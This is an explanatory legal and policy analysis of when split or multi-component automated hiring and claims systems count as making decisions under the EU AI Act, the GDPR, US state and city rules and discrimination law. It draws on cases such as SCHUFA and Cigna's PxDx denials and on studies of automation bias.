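Even if the company accepts the job, it may not be able to inspect the components. When someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give the new provider technical documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not protect a vendor whose examples or marketing promote those uses, but a vendor of truly general software can exclude them honestly. Its customer would then have to assess a combination of components without seeing how they work inside. A later section covers liability for damage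 caused by such combinations.

A tool that only puts documents in order is also hard to classify. Suppose it groups similar CVs and shows people from warehouses first, then shops, then offices. It gives nobody a score and hides no CVs. In the visa example, the Commission allows the exemption as long as the tool does not filter out documents or rank them "in a manner that evaluates", and this vendor would say that grouping is not evaluating. In the recruitment chapter, however, the Commission lists "prioritising certain applications" as a form of influence. The order may hardly matter if the manager reads every CV, but it matters a lot if she stops after 200 and never reaches the people from offices. The provider has to classify the tool before selling it, and may not know at that point how far its customers will read.

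AI agents make this problem of timing worse. The Commission extends the rule on combinations to agentic systems that coordinate "through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 mentions agentic systems without that condition. Read literally, it would deny the exemption to a date converter just because an agent calls it, which the Commission presumably does not mean. Either way, an agent may choose its tools while it works, so the combination of tools used to decide an applicant's case may not exist when the provider has to classify the system. A provider could limit the agent to a fixed list of tools and assess what they can do together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten tools can already form 1,013 groups of two or more.

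### Who checks a claimed exemption?

The provider decides for itself whether Article 6(3) applies. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. According to the Commission, the assessment should cover the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it, and why it does not profile people. The list does not separately mention the other systems that will use the output, although a careful provider could describe them as part of the intended purpose. The Commission encourages deployers, but does not require them, to look up a claimed exemption in the database before buying.

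National market surveillance authorities can request the assessment, re-examine the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent the rules. For a large company, the Act caps fines for breaches of a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority would need evidence of the provider's intent, which may be easy to find when one vendor has split a ranker into smaller components, but much harder when three vendors built the components without knowing about each other.

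In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, more than 100 civil society organisations urged them to remove the exemption, arguing that companies would have an incentive to classify their own systems as harmless. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, and that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines.

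The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies much of that time. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

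The new regulation also shortened the registration of exempt systems. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration, but Parliament and Council kept it, calling it crucial for public accountability. They dropped the requirements that providers list the countries where the system is on sale and summarize their grounds for claiming the exemption. The public will therefore be able to see that a parser's provider has invoked the narrow procedural condition, but not the provider's reasons. Authorities can still demand the full assessment.

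If a provider markets a high-risk system before December 2027, the Act will generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. This rule is harder to apply to a pipeline, because its owner may replace one module at a time. It is unclear under the regulation whether a new summariser is a significant change to the whole pipeline or just an update to a part of it.

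The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft for consultation, so the wording on split architectures could still change. Even the final version would not bind the courts. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation, originally due to close on 23 June, ran until 23 July, and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

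### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already dealt with a decision split into steps under the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

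SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

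In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was solely automated because SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. The score affected people significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

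The Court then considered SCHUFA's reading, in which the score was mere preparation and the lender's refusal was the only decision. If an employee of the lender signed the refusal, the lender could say that its decision was not solely automated, and SCHUFA could say that its automated processing was not a decision, so both could escape Article 22. OQ would also lose the right to an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender generally would not know how the score worked. The Court concluded that this reading risked circumvention of Article 22 and left a gap in legal protection. The Commission's rule on split architectures rests on the same concern.

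One drawback of the judgment is that a credit agency's duties now depend on what its customers do. The same score may be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The Court also did not define "draws strongly". It relied on how often refusals followed low scores, but that figure alone cannot prove that a bank relied on the score. A bank that investigated every applicant independently would have an identical record if it reached the same conclusions as SCHUFA by looking at the same unpaid bills. This is the problem of the two filters again. To tell the banks apart, an investigator would have to find out what each does when the score and the rest of the file disagree.

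Article 22's exceptions are also hard for a scoring agency to use. A lender may need a decision to enter into a contract with the applicant, but the agency usually makes no such contract. It would have to rely on consent or national legislation. The Court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring qualified, but left that question to the court in Wiesbaden.

In the warehouse pipeline, the ranker falls under Article 22 for the 980 applicants below the cut-off even without the SCHUFA judgment. No human looked at their cases, so their rejection was solely automated on any reading. The judgment matters more for the 20 whose pages reached the manager. If she interviews the five with the highest scores almost every time, she draws strongly on the ranker. If she sees only the summaries, applying the judgment would require arguing that a page of prose can be a decision, as a probability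 can. The Court's definition is broad enough to allow that argument. A later section examines the evidence on how far human reviewers in her position really decide.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a different kind of score. The public employment service wanted to calculate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups, with advisers free to override the result. A lower court had accepted that the advisers made the decisions. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside because the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined a jobseeker's group, even though advisers had the formal power to override it.

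In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an agency's automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had actually used her data, and that giving her a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that an agency might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. That is a but-for test applied to the inputs of a single component. From such an explanation, Ines would learn that she was rejected because the system recorded two years of experience, and that seven would have been enough. She would discover the parser's error only if she noticed that the two was wrong.

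The AI Act and the GDPR therefore apply different tests. The AI Act's test depends mainly on what the provider intended before it sold the system. In SCHUFA, the Court looked at what the recipients of a score did with it. A tool whose output customers rarely follow can be high-risk under the AI Act without making any automated decisions under the GDPR. The next section compares other wordings that American legislators have tried for the same threshold.

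The 2026 regulation did not amend Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission had separately proposed changing the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. An organisation could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposed text keeps the terms "decision" and "based solely on automated processing", which the Court interpreted in SCHUFA, so a score that a lender draws on strongly could still count as a decision.

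## How do American rules draw the line, and have they worked?

American lawmakers have also had to decide how much a tool must contribute to a decision before the law applies to it. The rules that matter for the warehouse company are a Colorado statute, a California privacy regulation and a New York City ordinance. All three cover the ranker as it stands, but they differ over the parser, the summariser and a ranker that a vendor has split into pieces.

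### Three thresholds

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people or constraining the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

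California's threshold is much higher. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy agency had first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor, but it dropped this proposal in 2025.

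New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

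| | How an employer stays outside | Main duties of an employer inside |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Show that the output was trivial or did not affect the outcome | Notice, an explanation after a rejection, data correction, human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | Have a qualified person analyse each case, with power to change the result | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
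| New York City | Give another criterion at least as much weight, and never let the output overrule it | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates |

Colorado combines a low threshold with light duties. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law the governor signed on 14 May 2026 removed an earlier law's requirements to assess impacts, adopt a risk management policy and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. California exempts a hiring tool from its opt-out and appeal duties if the tool only assesses ability to do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination.

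*Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's. It asks the state to presume that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act when a human keeps full authority over the decision. The warehouse manager would formally meet that condition, even though she never looks at the other 980 CVs.

### Summaries and components in Colorado

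Colorado's Act excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". Mayer Brown's account of this exclusion has "or" in place of "of". That wording would exclude any summary that a person is going to read, including the page on Ruth, whereas the Act's wording arguably excludes only summaries of paperwork, such as a list of incomplete forms.

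A separate exclusion covers summaries for human review if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, would define such an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A page describing Ruth as a weak fit could therefore bring the summariser under the Act. But her page left out her forklift licence, and an omission is hard to class as an opinion, so the summariser could still qualify for the exclusion even if the omission lost her the interview.

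The parser's vendor may come under the Act even if the parser doesn't score anyone. A firm counts as a developer if it makes a component and designs, markets or contracts for it to be used in a covered system, unless another firm builds the component into such a system without the maker's actual knowledge. The vendor's duties as a developer are less clear. Developers must give documentation to companies that deploy a covered system "developed by the developer", but the parser may not be a covered system by itself.

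The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a firm that builds another developer's covered technology into its own product to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. If the parser's vendor knew that the parser misread overlapping dates, the warehouse company might then find out.

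Ines could also challenge the data behind her ranking. The Act lets rejected applicants correct inaccurate personal data, though not scores or predictions. Her record wrongly lists two years of experience, so she could correct it and ask a person to reconsider. The August draft would also require the company to disclose her score and the data behind it if the score was a principal reason for rejecting her.

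### When is a factor too small to count?

The Act does not define "de minimis", so the attorney general's office, the Department of Law, asked in August for comments on two definitions. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. The fact that other factors mattered more is not enough to make it de minimis. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not substantial, and it may not count as substantial if other relevant factors, independent of the output, played a significantly larger role.

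A vendor can avoid Standard 2 more easily than Standard 1 by splitting a tool. Suppose a vendor replaces the ranker's single score with ten tools that each supply a tenth of the total. Any of them could tip a close case, so it would be hard to call any of them trifling under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the vendor could argue that each tool played a small role because the other nine together played one nine times as large. If that argument worked for every tool, all ten would count as de minimis, even though 980 people had lost their chance because of them.

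Colorado's Act has no express rule for adding outputs together, unlike the European Commission's draft, which has one for split architectures. A regulator could still reply that the ten tools are one technology, or that scores from tools in the same set are not really independent factors.

The department adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Under Rule 6.1, it would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that someone independently reviewed substantial other information, or that the employer consistently applied a hard cut-off. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of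 Commerce, supported the choice of Standard 2 but objected to the presumption.

The Chamber argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds will trigger it, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". This is a real problem, which also arose with banks whose refusals matched SCHUFA's scores. The Chamber would replace the consistency condition with questions about the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work.

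The case for keeping the condition is that the employer holds the records and can arrange its process to produce evidence, while an applicant cannot know what the manager looked at. Standard 1 gave a good example, in which the decision-maker records a judgement before seeing the output. That record would separate independent agreement from deference much better than a later statement that the reviewer had been free to disagree.

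The problem in Tomas's case also arises with the cut-off defence. The manager may have a documented and consistent licence requirement, but she never applied it to him. Under the August wording, the question was whether the decision-maker "made the decision based on" the other factor, so an employer should not be able to rely on a requirement that was never applied.

The August text also applied the presumption to outputs that screen the data a decision-maker receives. This clause matters for the 980 because the manager reviewed nothing about them. Crenshaw describes the October presumption only in terms of outputs that the decision-maker reviewed. Without the screening clause, the ranker would still meet the Act's definition by constraining the manager's options, but the attorney general would have to prove its influence without the presumption.

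SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, wants an exception for automation that selects applications for human review. If software picks 20 suspicious applications from 1,000 and approves the rest, this harms nobody directly, and a person decides the 20 difficult cases. In the warehouse pipeline, though, picking 20 applications from 1,000 means rejecting the other 980 people. An exception would have to depend on what happens to the people the software doesn't select.

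The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay objected instead that the draft rules were too weak. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Chamber asked for a grace period of at least a year after publication, but the department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before the attorney general can sue.

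The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law that this Act replaced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The department kept the January date in its draft rules, but it is unclear whether any suspension extends to the new Act.

### The hiring pipeline under each rule

Suppose the warehouse company hires in all three places and is large enough for California's privacy law, which applies, for example, above roughly $28 million in annual revenue. The likely results are:

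| Component | Colorado | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Doubtful alone, but its vendor may be a developer | Not alone | Probably not, if it only converts text |
| Ranker with a top-20 cut | Covered | Covered for the 980 | Covered |
| Summariser | Doubtful | Covered only if the manager's review is inadequate | Probably not, if it gives no rating or recommendation |
| Ranker split into three equally weighted scores | Probably covered, but open to argument | Covered for the 980 | May escape |

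California's rule covers the split ranker because the test is whether a person was involved, and nobody was involved in the 980 rejections, however many tools produced them. The company could avoid the rule by having a qualified person analyse every application, but that would use up much of the time the ranker was bought to save. It might be tempted to have someone approve the rejections in batches instead. A later section examines how much difference such approvals make.

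For the 20 who reach the manager, the outcome under California's rules depends on what she reads. If she reads only the summaries, she may not have analysed the other relevant information, so the summariser's output might count as substantially replacing her judgement. Giving her the CVs as well would help the company only if she used them.

New York's weighting test is the easiest to avoid by splitting a decision among several tools. If three tools each contribute a third of the total score, no score has more weight than another, and the employer does not rely on any one of them alone. The city could answer that the total is the output. But Local Law 144 covers only outputs derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and the employer would say that the total came from a spreadsheet adding three numbers.

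A spreadsheet would be a less useful way to avoid the law in Colorado. The Act defines the technology by its use of personal data and computation, whether or not it involves AI, and the exclusion for spreadsheets applies only to those that require human analysis. A spreadsheet that passes its top 20 rows straight to the summariser requires no such analysis. The Chamber has asked Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, arguing that they exercise no discretion. That would exempt the line of code that keeps the top 20, even though this cutoff closed the other 980 cases.

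Colorado's exclusions would also treat the three ordinary products from the previous section differently. The Act excludes databases and search regardless of their influence, so the search for "forklift" that removed 700 people might be exempt. Routine scheduling is exempt only if it does not materially influence selection. The scheduler would fail that condition because it gave 20 interview slots to the people who replied fastest and none to the other 130 qualified people.

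### What happened in New York

Only New York's rule, Local Law 144, has been in force long enough to produce much evidence. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 posted bias audits (4.6% of the sample) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

Those figures do not show the compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 used a covered tool. If 20 did, 18 audits would be close to full compliance, but if 200 did, fewer than one in ten had complied. An employer that decides its ranker does not outweigh the recruiter's opinion does not have to publish that decision, so its website looks the same as if it had no ranker or was ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The AI Act's public register of claimed exemptions should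 make a lack of disclosure somewhat easier to interpret in Europe.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above the regulators' 80% benchmark. The tools may have been fairly even-handed, but an employer with a worse result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law didn't cover it and publish nothing. The posted audits are therefore a poor sample of the tools in use.

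*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It found that because the law's definitions were unclear, auditors, vendors and employers had to decide for themselves what it covered in practice.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how New York City enforced its law on automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department.

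The 17 cases were potential violations, and 32 companies cannot represent the whole city. But both offices reviewed the same companies, so the gap between 1 and 17 cases reflects a difference in their methods. The small number of complaints is also weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool ranked them, and those who do know may not reach the right office.

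Local Law 144 has produced some audits, but neither study shows whether it made hiring fairer. Its threshold also made enforcement harder. To prove that an employer should have posted an audit, the city may need to know how much weight the employer gave a score, and the employer can withhold the audit by deciding that the weight was too small to require one.

### Stages and totals in discrimination law

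American courts dealt with divided hiring decisions long before these laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including practices with a *disparate impact*, which disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend such a practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

Federal agencies set out the four-fifths rule in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below 80% of the highest group's rate. They would check the whole selection process first and examine its components if the whole showed adverse impact, but usually not otherwise. This "bottom line" approach can detect small gaps that accumulate from stage to stage, but it can miss a discriminatory stage that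 a later one offsets.

The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required employees who wanted promotion to supervisor to pass a written test before it would consider them further. It then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
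| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 68% |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 170% |

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had failed the test after serving as provisional supervisors. The state argued that the final result was favourable to Black candidates as a group. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence, because Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete.

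Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the group's final result should matter. He also noted that an employer could fold the test score into one overall decision, and applicants could then challenge the score only if the final decisions had a disparate impact. The warehouse company could do the same by dropping the top-20 cut and giving the ranker's score a heavy weight in a single final ranking. The score might exclude the same people, but without a separate barrier like the one in *Teal*.

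Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a plaintiff must normally show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact. But if the plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may analyse the whole process as one practice.

In the earlier four-stage example, group Y finished at 66% of group X's rate, but the four-fifths rule would not flag any single stage. Courts also use tests of statistical significance, and many look for a gap of at least two standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap at every stage reaches that threshold, so a plaintiff could challenge the stages one by one. With 100 in each group, the largest gap at any stage is only about 1.3 standard deviations, while the gap for the whole process is about 2.1. A plaintiff might then have good evidence against the whole process but not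 enough against any single stage.

Software makes it harder to use the exception. A pipeline that logs who passed each filter is easy to separate into stages, so an employer with good records could insist on proof for each one. A plaintiff would have a better argument when components depend closely on one another, as the parser and the ranker do. A memorandum accompanying the 1991 Act says that courts may treat "functionally-integrated" parts of one test or criterion as a single practice. A single model that reads a CV and makes a decision would be even easier to treat as one practice, though its decisions would be harder to explain.

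Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give this enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, then told its staff to close charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of that September. The order could not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still bring their own cases, and states can still enforce state discrimination laws. Colorado's new Act preserves discrimination claims under state law and divides fault between developers and deployers.

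As of 2026, private plaintiffs carry more of the burden of proof, and they start with little information. Ines knows she did not get an interview. To bring a disparate-impact claim, she would need the pass rates of hundreds of other applicants at each stage, and she would probably have to sue before a court would order the company to produce them.

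## Does the person who signs off still decide?

The warehouse company can tell Ines, and most regulators, that a human manager chooses whom to interview. Under California's rule, that answer would hold for the 20 applicants the manager sees, if she analyses each case properly. Many other employers could give the same answer. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

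But the manager may have little left to decide by the time she signs off. Earlier components can limit her options, frame what she reads about each one, or send her work too fast for her to recheck it.

### Who reaches the last stage

The manager can approve only candidates in the ranker's top 20. The way a shortlist is chosen can also have a large effect on how many finalists succeed at the last step. Across two experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés.

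In this case the influence was probably for the better. The AI ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. But a pass rate covers only the people on the list, so it can't be used to tell whether the list left out someone good.

### Following a biased recommendation

People often accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to question it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Wilson and colleagues looked for something similar in hiring, with 528 participants recruited online in the United States. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, which helped to hide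 the purpose of the study.

One round had no AI advice. In the others, a simulated AI recommended one candidate from each group, moderately favoured one group, or recommended candidates from one group only. The researchers based some of the moderate biases on the preferences of real language models. They used a simulation partly because real hiring data are almost impossible to get, as senior author Aylin Caliskan explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

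Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose the two groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

That 90% refers to which group got most of the three places. Anyone who skips the unqualified candidate leaves out one of the four qualified ones, so one group gets two places and the other gets one. If participants favoured each group half the time, every qualified candidate would have a 75% chance of an interview. At 90%, the favoured candidates have a 95% chance and the others 55%. The second rate is 58% of the first, well below the four-fifths benchmark, even though everyone chosen was qualified and no single choice was a mistake.

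The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how people break ties, but weaker evidence about what they do when the AI recommends someone plainly worse. The study did not specifically select professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants who thought the AI's advice was poor or unimportant still followed it under certain conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand led participants to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype 13% more often.

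Reviewers can do better when they have information that the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff could compare a score with what the caller had told them, and they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

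Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Differences in what the reviewers knew might explain part of that disagreement. The warehouse manager knows only what is on the 20 pages, so she has a fair chance of noticing when a page contradicts a score, but she has no way of noticing that the summariser left out Ruth's licence.

### Summaries that recommend nothing

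Colorado's exclusions treat many summaries as harmless if they contain no score, ranking or recommendation. Two experiments suggest that a summary can still change its readers' opinions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and user reviews of products. Both affected opinions of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the user reviews, and often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. A manager's honest statement that she made up her own mind is therefore weak evidence that the summariser had no effect.

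*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw none did.

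Neither experiment asked anyone to choose between job applicants. A manager who has to justify her choice may read more critically than a shopper, or she may be more rushed. Still, there is no obvious reason for summaries to lose their influence when they describe a person.

Summaries of applicants can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their experience. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared AI-written résumé summaries for candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. In one pair, both for a senior applied scientist job, GPT-4o-mini matched one candidate to a "collaborative and innovative environment" and the other to the role's "collaborative and communicative aspects". The first sentence scored 0.97 and the second 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for language that presents someone as active and capable.

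That pair is an extreme example, and the scores probably exaggerate the difference between two very similar sentences. A manager might not react to the word "innovative". But if she did, nobody reading a single summary would find anything wrong with it. An auditor would have to compare many summaries to see who gets the warmer words.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-documented dispute over the pace of review comes from health insurance. For more than a decade, Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient receives a test or treatment, software compares the code for that service with the diagnosis code the patient's doctor submitted. If the two match under Cigna's coverage policy, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

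In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through this process in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than 10 seconds per claim. This estimate does not depend on the 1.2-second average, though both rely on Cigna's internal records.

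Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials, for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed his doctor's diagnosis. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

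Cigna replied that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It said patients have already had their treatment and should not get a bill if they used an in-network provider. The company described PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

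The 94% figure is good for most patients, but it doesn't show who decides the other 6%. To know that, we would need the number of mismatched claims that the medical directors chose to pay, which neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report gives. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

In July 2023, patients sued in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Their health plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. It also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only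 a licensed health professional to deny care as unnecessary.

The ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked, because at that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true. The court dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients also lost their remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and those patients offered no evidence in reply.

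In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

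If that description is right, the software has already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with the policy, so a doctor who mostly checks the same things will nearly always get the same result, whether the check takes a second or a minute. More time would help only if the doctor also had more information, such as the patient's medical record.

Whoever wrote Cigna's list made most of the decisions. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. It did not need to change anything about the doctors who would sign the denials. Cigna could argue that medical judgement went into the policy, and that repeating it for every vitamin D test would waste money. That may be a sensible way to handle cheap, routine claims.

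The case continues with two patients, after a fourth left it under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

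The warehouse company could copy this arrangement by asking the manager to approve the ranker's 980 rejections in batches. At the pace ProPublica reported, she would finish in under 20 minutes. Reading each CV for one minute would take her more than 16 hours.

### Who takes the blame

Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a medical director's signature, and its vague wording made him suspect that the director had not taken much care. People like this director risk becoming "moral crumple zones", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built or bought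 it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused mainly on the pilots' errors, and less on how years of automation had affected their skills and their understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

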